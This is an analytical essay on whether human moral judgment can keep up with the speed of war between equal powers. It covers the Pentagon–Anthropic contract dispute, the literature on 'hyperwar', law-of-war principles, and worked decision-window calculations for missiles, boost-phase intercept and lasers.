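# Human moral judgment and the speed of war between equal powers: whether the two can be balanced

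## The claim that human judgment is too slow for war between equals

Peer conflict is war between states of comparable military power, each able to threaten the other's sensors, communications and bases. For at least twenty-five years, soldiers, officials and engineers have argued that such a war would move too fast for people to weigh each use of force, and some have concluded that a military must give up either moral judgment or the ability to defend itself. In 2026, newspapers reported a hypothetical posed by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in which the United States had only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. He said a person could not manage the interception in that time, so a machine would have to.

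### The 90-second missile and the Anthropic dispute

Michael's question came out of a contract negotiation with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic won access to the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, ahead of the other large AI companies, and signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. Michael took over the department's AI work a month later and read the terms. He told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication, that he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including using Claude to plan missile and bomb strikes. The two sides then bargained for three months, often with Michael describing a situation and Anthropic saying whether it could bend its rules to allow it.

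In one of these stories, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and an AI-directed laser could shoot them down. Michael said Anthropic granted an exception. In another story, a missile barrage arrives at hypersonic speed and leaves 90 seconds to respond. An automated defense could stop it safely, but a person could not.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic answered. Michael says the company allowed that this might be an exception too but wanted him to call each time he needed one, and that 20 people in the room could confirm this. Albergotti (2026), the journalist who broke the story, gives a similar account in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, citing people familiar with the administration. According to them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon should check with the company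 in the middle of the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every contract draft the company had proposed would let its models support missile defense.

The reports also differ on basic facts. Albergotti dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles heading for American soil. The Philadelphia Inquirer, carrying a Washington Post story, dates it to January 2026 and describes a single intercontinental ballistic missile. Neither account mentions 90 seconds. That number comes from interviews Michael gave to Pirate Wires and the podcast All-In (2026) in early March, after the talks had collapsed. In the published accounts of those interviews, he doesn't tie it to a particular missile, range or sensor, although the time available to respond depends on all three.

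Apart from the disputed phone call, the parties agree on a good deal. In podcast remarks quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael recalled that Anthropic offered exceptions for both the missile and the drone swarm. He objected to listing permitted uses because, he said, nobody could predict twenty years of them, and he wanted a single clause covering all lawful use. Anthropic refused the clause and kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's reason for the second was that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026). His objection is that today's machines would make such decisions badly, which leaves open whether a person could make them in time.

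After the quarrel, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a rule meant for foreign adversaries. Anthropic announced it would sue, and Fortune (2026) reported that several legal experts doubted the designation would stand.

It is doubtful how much of this concerned real weapons. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, discussed the episode in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. As far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build autonomous weapons on language models, and he thought Anthropic was right that such models are unfit for the job. So the 90-second missile scenario began as a test of contract wording. It is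 a fair question to put to a supplier, but it is weak evidence about how long anyone would have to decide in a war.

### From Adams to the "battlefield singularity"

The argument is much older than the current dispute. In "Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking," published in the US Army War College quarterly *Parameters*, Adams (2001) argued that weapons then in development, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers, would make war too fast for people to direct. The journal reprinted the article in 2011. The article predates both today's AI and the present generation of hypersonic missiles, so neither can be the origin of the worry. The forecast deserves some suspicion because it has gone unfulfilled for a quarter of a century, though weapons development has been moving in the direction Adams predicted.

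In 2017, John R. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, gave the idea a name, "hyperwar." Their article "On Hyperwar" described swarms of autonomous weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, as C4ISRNET (2017) reported. The word dates from the Second World War, when it referred to fighting in many theaters at once. Husain and Allen redefined it as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The American colonel John Boyd formulated this decision cycle, and military writers on both sides of the Pacific now commonly use it.

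They reason that a person needs some minimum of time and attention for each decision, and that people tire. Software does not tire, and anyone can copy it, so a commander with enough computers has as many decision-makers as he wants. A force run this way, they argue, can bring its sensors and weapons together at one point, overwhelm the enemy there, and disperse before reinforcements arrive. It only needs to be stronger at that place and moment, not larger overall. People would supply "broad, high-level inputs" and machines would make the thousands of decisions below that level. This is an argument from principle, not based on any battle or trial, and Husain's own company published the book in which it appears. But it explains why speed would matter beyond the single intercept, which Michael's hypothetical does not.

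Chinese officers were writing along similar lines. Kania (2017) surveyed open Chinese-language sources on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She found that some PLA thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity," a point past which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would then keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Several of these writers also paired autonomous systems with directed-energy weapons and called the result "light warfare," which is close to what Adams envisioned sixteen years earlier.

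Kania thought a consensus within the PLA was unlikely, as was an imminent move to full autonomy. The PLA's leaders distrust subordinates and like to centralize command. This could draw them to AI as a way around poorly trained officers, or it could just as well make them refuse to give a machine any authority. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the military's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

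Her study also shows how much the two militaries read each other. PLA writers followed American programs closely and had begun to borrow American terms for the human role. American writers in turn cite the Chinese, as Paul Scharre did in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), where he warned that the effects of people ceding control could be catastrophic. He was still describing a drift toward the singularity in the interview announced in CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025). Because the two sides cite each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. It may still matter a great deal in practice, because each side can act on what it believes the other is about to do.

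By 2026 the argument had also appeared in popular writing. In *The Dilemma of Autonomous Weapons*, Ciccone (2026) wrote that hypersonic missiles can leave less than ten seconds, that lasers disable targets in milliseconds, and that "a perfect balance may not exist" between human judgment and the speed needed to survive. Ciccone is an engineer in Florida, and his essay is not an authority on missiles or law, but it is useful because he spells out the whole chain of reasoning, including the last step, which officials tend to leave unsaid.

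### The kill chain and the person's place in it

Every version of the claim concerns the kill chain, meaning the steps from detecting a target to checking the result of an attack on it. A sensor detects something, and people or software identify it, then decide whether to attack and with what weapon. After the weapon fires, sensors check whether the target is gone. If it is not, the chain starts again. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets.

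In Michael's missile example, Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration plans to build partly in orbit, would first have to detect the launch. It would then have to tell a warhead from a decoy or an empty missile body and choose an interceptor to suit the trajectory. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might do this sorting. The decision window runs from detection to the last moment when a response can still work, and identifying the warhead uses up part of it before anyone has made a decision.

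Militaries distinguish three ways of placing a person in this chain:

- **Human in the loop.** The weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives as an example Project Maven, a Pentagon program whose software searches drone imagery for possible targets and passes them to people, who decide.
- **Human on the loop.** The weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, a power usually called a veto. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, works this way in its automatic mode: it picks targets by radar, ranks the threat and fires.
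- **Human out of the loop.** The weapon selects and attacks targets with no person able to intervene in time. Horowitz described a munition that flies to an area, compares what it sees with a trained image of a Russian tank, and dives on the first match. Nobody can recall it after launch.

Autonomous weapons are not new. Horowitz put the number of militaries that have them at about 40 and dated the first of these weapons to the early 1980s. A Phalanx operator who faces more incoming missiles than he can handle switches the algorithm on and lets it shoot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition covers weapons with or without a human supervisor.

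These definitions depend largely on whether the supervisor can intervene "in time". Suppose he needs three seconds to recognize a mistake and press the stop button. He has a veto if the gun waits five seconds before firing, but if it waits only one, he is out of the loop, regardless of the arrangement's official name or how well the button works. The same equipment can therefore be in one category during a quiet patrol and another during a mass attack.

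Even when no person takes part in the engagement, somebody chose to launch the tank-hunting munition into that area on that day. Horowitz argued that responsibility lies in that choice, and that the duty is the same for a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile and an autonomous weapon. Critics reply that a choice made an hour earlier, about a place the commander could not see, involves little judgment. That disagreement is behind the phrase "meaningful human control," the disputed standard that people must keep enough understanding of, and influence over, an attack to be responsible for it.

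### What moral judgment has to settle

The law of war makes the idea of moral judgment specific by requiring anyone who plans or decides on an attack to answer three questions. Of all treaties, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states these questions most fully. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts the underlying principles.

*Distinction* determines who and what an attacker may target. Combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives are lawful targets. Other civilians and their property are not, and neither are soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of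 *precautions*, the attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These questions differ in kind, which matters for any argument about time. Recognizing a Russian tank with a classifier settles only part of the question of distinction, because the crew may be surrendering. It also doesn't settle proportionality, which requires weighing the danger to people in the house next to the tank against the value of destroying the tank to the campaign that afternoon. Horowitz made the point with an older weapon, a missile that homes in on radar signals and will destroy the radar it finds even if that radar is on top of a school.

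The same three questions raise few difficulties when applied to Michael's missile. Nobody is aboard. Intercepting it endangers civilians chiefly through debris, and the missile itself is usually a far greater danger to them. The precaution that matters is verifying that the object is an attacking missile and not, say, a satellite launch. Michael made a similar point when he called an automatic response low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you." The scenario that allows the least time of any in the debate therefore also requires unusually little moral judgment, and its lesson can't be applied to an attack on a town without further argument.

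Some people want more than compliance with these rules. In the view Ciccone sketches before turning to the military case, a machine that cannot feel the gravity of ending a life removes the moral actor from the killing, even if it picks the right target every time. On that view, a slow machine would be just as objectionable as a fast one. Most of the argument about peer conflict is about the narrower question of whether anyone can make the required judgments in time.

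### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the claim looks like this:

1. The weapons of peer conflict leave too little time between detection and the last useful response.
2. Moral judgment about an attack needs more time than that.
3. A side that waits for such judgment loses to a side that does not.
4. No arrangement keeps both the judgment and the speed.

Therefore no balance between them exists.

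The first premise is about physics and sensors, and researchers can test it by measuring each weapon. What a person can judge in a given time is a question for psychology, but it also depends on which of the three legal questions is still open when the alarm sounds. The claim that the slower side loses is about war as a whole. It could be false even if the slower side lost many individual engagements, because wars also depend on stocks of munitions, deception, allies and the consequences of mistakes.

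The first two lines of the argument also don't specify whether they apply to some engagements or to every engagement. It is easy to accept that they apply to some, and navies have had the Phalanx for decades because they accepted this. But the conclusion follows only if the lines apply to every engagement, including a strike on a bridge that a staff has been planning for days.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which surprisingly few of the people who worry about speed hold. Michael does not hold it, since he said that the military is writing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk, which would keep some speed and some human judgment. The PLA writers whom Kania read would move the commander from in the loop to on the loop, with final authority intact. Husain and Allen keep people as the source of high-level direction. Even Ciccone thinks that a president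 could set limits in advance for conventional weapons and review them every day or two, though he then gives reasons to doubt that this would hold. All of them try to move human judgment, either to before the engagement or to a level above it. The dispute is over whether judgment survives that move, which the speed of missiles does not settle.

### Two meanings of "perfect balance"

The conclusion is also ambiguous. A perfect balance could mean one that gives up nothing on either side, so that every attack receives the judgment it would have received with unlimited time and every response comes as quickly as the fastest machine could deliver it. A single engagement in which sound judgment takes longer than the decision window is enough to show that no such balance exists. The skeptic can easily show this, but very little follows from it. Triage, for example, is possible even though hospitals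 do not give every patient unlimited attention.

The phrase could also mean the best available compromise, one that no feasible alternative improves on when losses in both judgment and defense are considered. Such a compromise exists whenever there are several options and a way to rank them. Ranking them is hard because people who agree on every fact about missiles may still disagree about how many mistaken attacks they would accept to save one base.

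Ciccone moves between the two senses in a few lines. He first says that the tension may prove "irreconcilable" in peer conflict, which is a claim about arrangements that give up nothing. He then says that "imperfect, messy compromises" remain, which concedes that there are compromises to compare. An official who wants the person out of the loop can go wrong at the same point, by showing that the ideal is impossible and then treating full autonomy as the only option left. The best compromise might be close to full autonomy for some weapons and far from it for others. For a particular weapon, it might even be bad enough that a government should decline to field the weapon at all, and someone has to compare the actual arrangements to find out.

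## How much time a missile leaves for a decision

The argument's first premise, that the weapons of peer conflict leave too little time for a decision, is the easiest to check because it depends on distances and speeds. The time a hypersonic missile leaves depends on its speed, but at least as much on how far away a sensor detects it, how far out the defender has to stop it, and how long the interceptor takes to get there. Public discussion mostly focuses on the missile's speed.

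### The formula

Suppose a radar and a launcher stand side by side at the place a missile is heading for. The radar picks up the missile at a distance Rd. The defender has to hit it no closer than Ri, since wreckage from a later hit could still do damage. The missile, flying at speed vt, takes (Rd − Ri)/vt seconds to get from the first point to the second. The interceptor flies at speed vi and needs Ri/vi seconds to reach the same spot, so it has to leave that much earlier. The radar and its computers also use up some time, ts, confirming the track and working out where to aim. Whatever is left is the decision window, D:

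D = (Rd − Ri)/vt − Ri/vi − ts

This is a simplification. Real interceptors need a few seconds to reach full speed, which shortens the window, and the air slows a diving missile, which lengthens it. The examples below set ts to zero, so a real crew would have less time than these examples show.

Each extra kilometer of detection range adds 1/vt seconds to the decision window, where vt is the missile's speed in kilometers per second. That is 3.3 seconds against a missile flying at 300 meters per second and half a second against one flying at 2 kilometers per second. Moving the intercept point a kilometer farther out shortens the window, because the missile reaches that point sooner and the interceptor takes longer to get there.

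For low-flying missiles, the curve of the Earth usually limits Rd before the power of the radar does. Engineers estimate the radar horizon with

d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometers and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. The formula is the geometry of a straight line grazing a sphere, with the Earth's radius enlarged by a third because air bends radar waves slightly downward.

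### Sea-skimmers and gliders

A ship with its radar 20 meters above the water can first detect an anti-ship missile flying at 10 meters when the missile comes over the horizon, about 31 km away. To hit it at 10 km with an interceptor that flies at 1 km/s, the ship must launch within about 61 seconds if the missile is subsonic, flying at 300 m/s, and within about 15 seconds if it is supersonic, flying at 850 m/s. Neither missile is hypersonic, and navies have faced both kinds for decades.

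A boost-glide vehicle is a hypersonic weapon that a rocket accelerates and that then glides, unpowered and maneuvering, through the upper atmosphere. At an altitude of 30 km, it comes over the same radar's horizon at a distance of about 732 km. If it flies at 2 km/s and the defender intercepts it at 50 km with an interceptor that flies at 1.5 km/s, the decision window is about 308 seconds. This is five times the window for the slow sea-skimmer, because the glider's height lets the radar detect it from farther away.

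However, a radar may not be powerful enough to detect a small object at the horizon. Wright and Tracy (2023) estimated in *Hypersonic Weapons* that ground radars could detect gliders of this kind at about 400 km or more. Detection at 400 km leaves a window of 142 seconds, and a delay until 250 km shortens it to 67 seconds.

| Missile | Detection range | Decision window |
|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimmer, radar on ship | 31 km | 61 s |
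| Supersonic sea-skimmer, radar on ship | 31 km | 15 s |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer, radar on aircraft | 404 km | about 22 min |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer, radar on aircraft | 404 km | about 7.5 min |
| Glider at 2 km/s, at the horizon | 732 km | 308 s |
| Glider at 2 km/s, typical radar | 400 km | 142 s |
| Glider at 2 km/s, late detection | 250 km | 67 s |

The two aircraft rows assume that a radar at 9,000 meters can distinguish a small missile from wave clutter at 404 km, which is a demanding assumption. They still show how much of the decision time depends on which sensors the defender has and can keep working. An enemy of comparable strength will try to shoot the aircraft down, jam its radar or cut its link to the ship. If the enemy succeeds, the crew loses 21 minutes even though the missile is no faster. This is probably the best reason to think that peer conflict in particular will shorten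 the time for decisions.

Allowing time for a second shot leaves less time to decide on the first. If the crew plans to intercept the subsonic missile at 20 km, with a second attempt at 10 km if the first fails, it has about 18 seconds before the first launch. It then has about 23 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit and to fire the next.

Below a certain detection range, the speed of the decision stops mattering. If the radar picks up the 2 km/s glider less than 117 km away, no interceptor can arrive in time, even if a computer launches it instantly. If a crew needed 30 seconds to decide, the radar would have to pick up the glider at least 177 km away. Taking the crew out of the decision would therefore help only against gliders detected between 117 and 177 km away.

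The case for automation is much stronger against a supersonic sea-skimming missile. A crew that needed 30 seconds would have to detect it at 44 km, but it doesn't come over the horizon until 31 km. A ship with only its own radar can either rely on a machine or accept the hit.

### What a 90-second warning implies

The formula can also be run backward, to find how far away a missile must be when it first appears in order to leave a given window:

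Rd = Ri + vt(D + Ri/vi + ts)

Emil Michael's 90 seconds could be either the time available for deciding or the whole time from detection to impact. In the first case, the 2 km/s glider must come into view at about 297 km. In the second, it comes into view at 180 km and the crew has only 32 seconds to decide.

Both distances are also shorter than the 400 km at which Wright and Tracy expect a ground radar to detect the missile. A first sighting that late would mean that the radar was weak or pointed the wrong way. It would also mean that the launch-detection satellites had missed the launch or been destroyed, or that their warning never reached the base. All of this could happen in a war between equals, but the defense would then already have lost much of its sensor network.

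### Between continents, about 25 minutes

The belief that hypersonic weapons cut warning to almost nothing comes largely from claims about intercontinental flight. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, was among those who instead calculated how much tactical warning a boost-glide attack would give. He built a simple model of a glider's path and applied it to Pentagon data from test flights of the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle-2 (HTV-2), an experimental American glider. On this approach, the warning time for a given glider depends on where it starts, what path it takes and which sensors cover that path.

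Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated the flight of a one-ton glider modeled on the HTV-2. Cameron Tracy was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favors arms control, and David Wright was at MIT. They calculated step by step how the glider's speed, direction and altitude changed under gravity, lift, drag and the curvature of the Earth. They then simulated a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket and compared the two.

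The glider starts gliding about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km/s. Air resistance then slows it. A glider that starts at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km.

A hypersonic glider takes about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on its usual high arc takes about 30. But a ballistic missile can arrive slightly before the glider if it flies a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path that somewhat reduces its range or payload. With a 500 kg warhead, which Tracy and Wright consider more realistic for a modern nuclear weapon, a missile on this path covers 8,500 km in about 21 minutes.

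They also traced the contrary belief partly to 2019 Senate testimony by the head of US Strategic Command. He said that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less, depending on where it was launched. The time saved in his example comes from launching closer to the target, which a submarine with ballistic missiles can also do.

Their model has an obvious weakness. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step*, the HTV-2 never completed a full flight test, and critics of the study said that newer designs fly very differently. Tracy replied that nobody had shown him data to support this. The dispute hardly affects flight time, because even a glider that lost no speed to the air would need about 19 minutes to cover 8,100 km at 7 km/s. Better aerodynamics therefore could not cut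 an intercontinental flight to a minute and a half.

Proponents had also claimed that satellites could not see the weapon coming, which would make its speed matter less. Tracy and Wright calculated how hot the glider gets and how brightly it shines in infrared, then compared that brightness with what the Defense Support Program, a series of American warning satellites dating from the 1970s, can detect. These satellites would first see the booster, which is as bright as any ICBM launch because it is the same kind of rocket. Tracy and Wright estimated that the glider itself then stays bright enough to detect for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three quarters of its maximum glide range. Near the poles, these older satellites see the glider at a bad angle and might lose it for a while. Newer satellites should be able to follow it for nearly the whole glide.

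In an intercontinental attack, the defender has about 20 minutes of warning. That gives a president little time to decide on nuclear retaliation, but no less time than ballistic missiles already allowed.

### The Pentagon's reply, and shorter ranges

Michael White, then the Pentagon's director for hypersonics, told Breaking Defense that the intercontinental arithmetic was right but "not the relevant metric." The United States was building only non-nuclear hypersonic weapons, for use within a theater of war. The alternatives there are subsonic bombers and cruise missiles, which take two hours or more to carry out a strike that would take a hypersonic weapon 10 to 20 minutes. An enemy can launch fighters, reload his air defenses and move his mobile launchers and command posts in two hours, but not in ten minutes.

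White is right that peers at war would most likely use these weapons within a theater. However, his comparison favors them somewhat because it uses the slowest alternatives. Wright and Tracy compared gliders with ballistic missiles of similar range whose warheads can maneuver as they re-enter the atmosphere. A glider that arrives at about Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) takes 20% longer than such a missile over 1,000 km, and about 30% longer over 2,000 to 3,000 km. If the enemy already has theater ballistic missiles, adding gliders does not reduce the minimum warning time a base has to plan for.

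China's DF-17 missile carries a glider that reportedly flies at Mach 5 to 10 over about 1,200 km. At an average of 2 km/s, the flight takes ten minutes.

The reassuring result about satellites doesn't carry over well to these ranges. In Tracy and Wright's model, the glider becomes too dim for the older satellites once it slows to about 3.5 km/s, and a theater glider may never fly faster than that. The newer satellites can detect it down to about 1.6 km/s, so they could follow a theater glider for much of its flight but might lose it toward the end. Both figures are for a vehicle as large as the HTV-2. The launch is easier to detect, since even the older satellites routinely spotted Iraq's small Scud missiles in 1991.

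A commander at a base in the western Pacific might therefore learn of a launch with most of ten minutes left, but have only a few minutes or less when his own radar is tracking the glider and an interceptor can still reach it. He can make some decisions in the longer interval, such as whether to send people to shelter or allow the air defenses to fire at all. Only the decision to launch a particular interceptor at a particular object has to be made within D.

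The other side of White's argument is that a fast weapon can give the attacker more time to decide, even though it gives the defender less. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for an hour. A cruise missile that takes two hours to get there would arrive too late, but a hypersonic missile that takes 15 minutes leaves the attacking staff up to 45 minutes to confirm what the object is and who is near it. The staff might not use those minutes that way, but the missile's speed would allow it.

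### Maneuver hides the destination

Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, its warhead moves through space under gravity alone, so a defender who has tracked it briefly can calculate where it will land. But a glider can turn. White's main objection to the infrared analysis was that detecting a glider isn't enough to intercept it. The defender also has to track it continuously and predict where it will be, he said, and it may even fly around the sector that a radar is searching. Tracy thought existing satellites were good enough to show that a missile was on its way, but he accepted that pinpointing it at every moment might take more of them.

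The two men were mostly talking about different things, one about warning and the other about aiming. In the formula, Rd should be the distance at which the defender knows enough to act, which can be much shorter than the distance at which the object first appears. A glider at 732 km might be heading for this base or for another island. If its course doesn't show which until 250 km, the crew has 67 seconds to commit an interceptor instead of 308, even though the radar tracked it throughout. In the four minutes in between, the crew can check for airliners and assign launchers, but they can't yet know whether their base is the target.

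Maneuvering also reduces a glider's speed and range. Wright and Tracy calculated that a glider at 4 km/s has to build up a sideways speed of about 1.7 km/s to turn by just 25 degrees. To do this it drops into denser air, where drag is greater. A glider that weaves to hide its destination therefore arrives more slowly, which reduces vt and lengthens the window again. Its ability to change course late in flight is also limited. Tracy and Wright's intercontinental glider could steer only about 200 km to the side and 400 km ahead once it had become too dim for the newer satellites. That leaves an area about the size of Pennsylvania, which is large for a defender choosing which bases to protect, but ground radars would be detecting the glider by then.

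A glider's speed also affects which defenses can reach it, however quickly people decide. American interceptors that work above the atmosphere can't engage anything below about 100 km, and gliders fly well below that. THAAD, an Army system for higher altitudes, has a minimum altitude of about 40 km, and gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly below it. That leaves short-range systems such as Patriot, which protect an area a few tens of kilometers in radius.

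Wright and Tracy studied when an interceptor could hit a dodging glider. A guided interceptor needs two to three times the sideways acceleration of its target. Sideways acceleration in air grows with the square of speed, so the comparison depends mostly on speed. Using estimates for the newest Patriot interceptor and for a glider like the HTV-2, they found that the interceptor has to be at least about as fast as the glider when they meet. This Patriot flies at roughly Mach 6. A glider that starts its final dive at Mach 10 stays above Mach 6 for much of the way down, so Patriot couldn't be expected to hit it reliably.

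The length of the decision window makes little difference against a fast glider, because the interceptor will probably miss whether a machine fires it instantly or a crew takes a minute to decide. Seconds do matter against a slower glider, which the interceptor has a fair chance of hitting.

The best-known combat record comes from Ukraine, whose air force reported in May 2023 that a Patriot battery had shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian missile that Moscow advertises as hypersonic. The Pentagon confirmed the interception within days, and Ukraine has claimed others since. The Kinzhal reportedly reaches Mach 10, but Wright and Tracy classify it as an air-launched ballistic missile that steers with fins as it descends. The interception shows that an existing defense can intercept a very fast missile. It is poor evidence about gliders, and it isn't clear from the public claims how much of the available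 time went to people and how much to software.

### The boost phase and Golden Dome

Of all missile defense plans, the one that allows the least time is hitting an ICBM in its boost phase, while its rocket is still burning. President Trump's order of January 27, 2025, which began the program now called Golden Dome, requires at a minimum "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept" (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). In the leading concept, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), interceptors in orbit would monitor the launch sites, leave orbit when a missile rises, and collide with it.

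Defenders attempt such a hurried interception because warheads are harder to identify once they are coasting through space. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an ICBM burns for three to five minutes, coasts through space for 20 to 30, and then falls through the atmosphere in under a minute. During the boost phase the missile is a single large target with a bright flame behind it, so the defender can see it plainly but has almost no time to act. Waiting for the coast gives him plenty of time, but by then the missile can release decoys that look like warheads, and he can't be sure which is which because light and heavy objects travel alike in a vacuum.

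An earlier study for the same society, the 2004 *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, had already named the short time for "detection, decision, launch, and interception" as the chief difficulty. The 2025 report uses North Korean missiles as examples. An interceptor must strike the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fueled ICBM, within about 260 seconds of launch to protect the whole continental United States. The limit for the Hwasong-18 is 145 seconds because its solid fuel burns faster.

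These seconds have to cover tracking the missile, deciding whether to fire, and the interceptor's flight. If satellites and computers needed 45 seconds to establish a track (a round figure, for illustration), 100 seconds would remain for the decision and the flight, and each second spent deciding would leave one less for the flight. For its maps of where interceptors could be based, the American Physical Society assumed "zero decision time," meaning that interceptors launch as soon as the computers have a firing solution. It then calculated that with 30 seconds for a decision, an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km/s would lose about 120 km of reach against the Hwasong-15 and about 135 km against the Hwasong-18, or about 4 to 4.5 km for each second.

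Suppose North Korea launches a Hwasong-18 toward the American West Coast, and its air and sea defenses reach only 100 km offshore. With zero decision time, a 5 km/s interceptor could reach the missile in time from a very small patch of sea outside those defenses, but 30 seconds of decision time would leave no safe position that works. If the same missile is heading for Boston, no safe position works even with zero decision time.

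The 145-second limit may also explain Michael's 90-second figure. If a defender has a firm track 55 seconds after launch, 90 seconds remain to stop a solid-fueled missile like this one in its boost phase. Michael was talking about Golden Dome, and one account of his scenario involved an ICBM. Nobody has published this explanation, and the match may be a coincidence. But the explanation fits the physics better than the idea that a hypersonic missile would go undetected until 90 seconds before impact.

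The report covers North Korea but not Russia or China, whose missiles are more numerous and more advanced, and it predicts that defending against those would be even harder. *The "Golden Dome"*, an invited talk for the American Physical Society, explains that the program would put interceptors in orbit because those on land, ships or aircraft cannot reach ICBMs in time from safe locations. A satellite can pass directly over Siberia or western China, but it moves on within minutes, so a great many satellites are needed to keep one always within reach.

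Decision time then depends on how many satellites a government can afford. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of how far each interceptor can reach. Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 km/s and could reach a missile 600 km away if it launched at once. If it waits 30 seconds for a decision, its reach falls to 480 km, and the number of satellites has to grow by a factor of (600/480)², or about 1.56. This is a crude estimate for an imaginary system, but it suggests that a government could in principle keep a person in this decision by paying for about half as many satellites again. Once the missile's burn time is so short that even an instant launch barely succeeds, no plausible number of extra satellites would make a 30-second wait possible.

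It is uncertain whether any such system will work. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reported that the earlier study found boost-phase defense virtually impossible in all but a few circumstances. AIP lists further studies, from 1987 and 2012, that cast doubt on space-based interceptors because of their size, cost and vulnerability to countermeasures. In September 2026, Stein and colleagues were still discussing the interceptors in the present plan as a choice for the United States to make. They argued that it would be a poor choice because Russia and China could easily find ways around the interceptors.

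The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 version of the American Physical Society's report, which found current systems inadequate even against a few North Korean missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Supporters of missile defense also point to Israel's Iron Dome, which reportedly stops 80 to 90% of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects the comparison. It is right at least on timing, because Iron Dome intercepts rockets near their targets and never has to chase one that is climbing away over a foreign country.

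That difference also affects how much judgment the decision needs. Michael's reason for calling an automatic response low-risk holds for a missile close to its target. But in the first two minutes after launch, the rocket might be carrying a satellite or flying a test, and its final direction may still change. The American Physical Society notes that a missile could start toward one part of the United States and then turn toward another.

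A successful hit may stop the rocket's engine without destroying the warhead. The live nuclear weapon would then fall short of its target. After a launch from North Korea, it could land in China, Russia, Canada or a different part of the United States. The American Physical Society calls this the shortfall problem and doubts that timing the interception can solve it. It adds that the warhead would probably fall on thinly populated land and that a nuclear war would already be under way. With zero decision time, somebody would have to weigh the danger to the people there against the danger to the target city before the launch.

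## Whether lasers and microwave weapons remove the time to decide

A defender who relies on interceptor missiles has to allow for their flight time, which shortens the decision window. A beam has almost none, since light covers 5 km in 17 microseconds, while an interceptor flying at 1 km/s needs 5 seconds. In 2001, Adams expected beam weapons, among others, to make war too fast for people to direct. But to do structural damage, a laser has to stay on one spot until the spot is hot enough to fail. This dwell time is usually several seconds.

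### How long a laser has to burn

A high-energy laser focuses a beam, usually infrared, on a small patch of the target. The patch heats up until the skin melts, a rotor arm softens or a battery behind it catches fire. The dwell time is

t = F·A/(τP)

where F is the energy per unit of area that makes the material fail, A is the area of the spot, P is the laser's power, and τ is the fraction of that power that gets through the air to the spot.

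Suppose a 50 kW laser puts 60% of its power on a spot 10 cm across, and the material fails at 2 kJ/cm². The spot has an area of about 79 cm², so the laser must deliver about 157 kJ, which takes about 5 seconds at 30 kW. If the laser then needs 2 seconds to move to the next target, it can engage about eight drones a minute.

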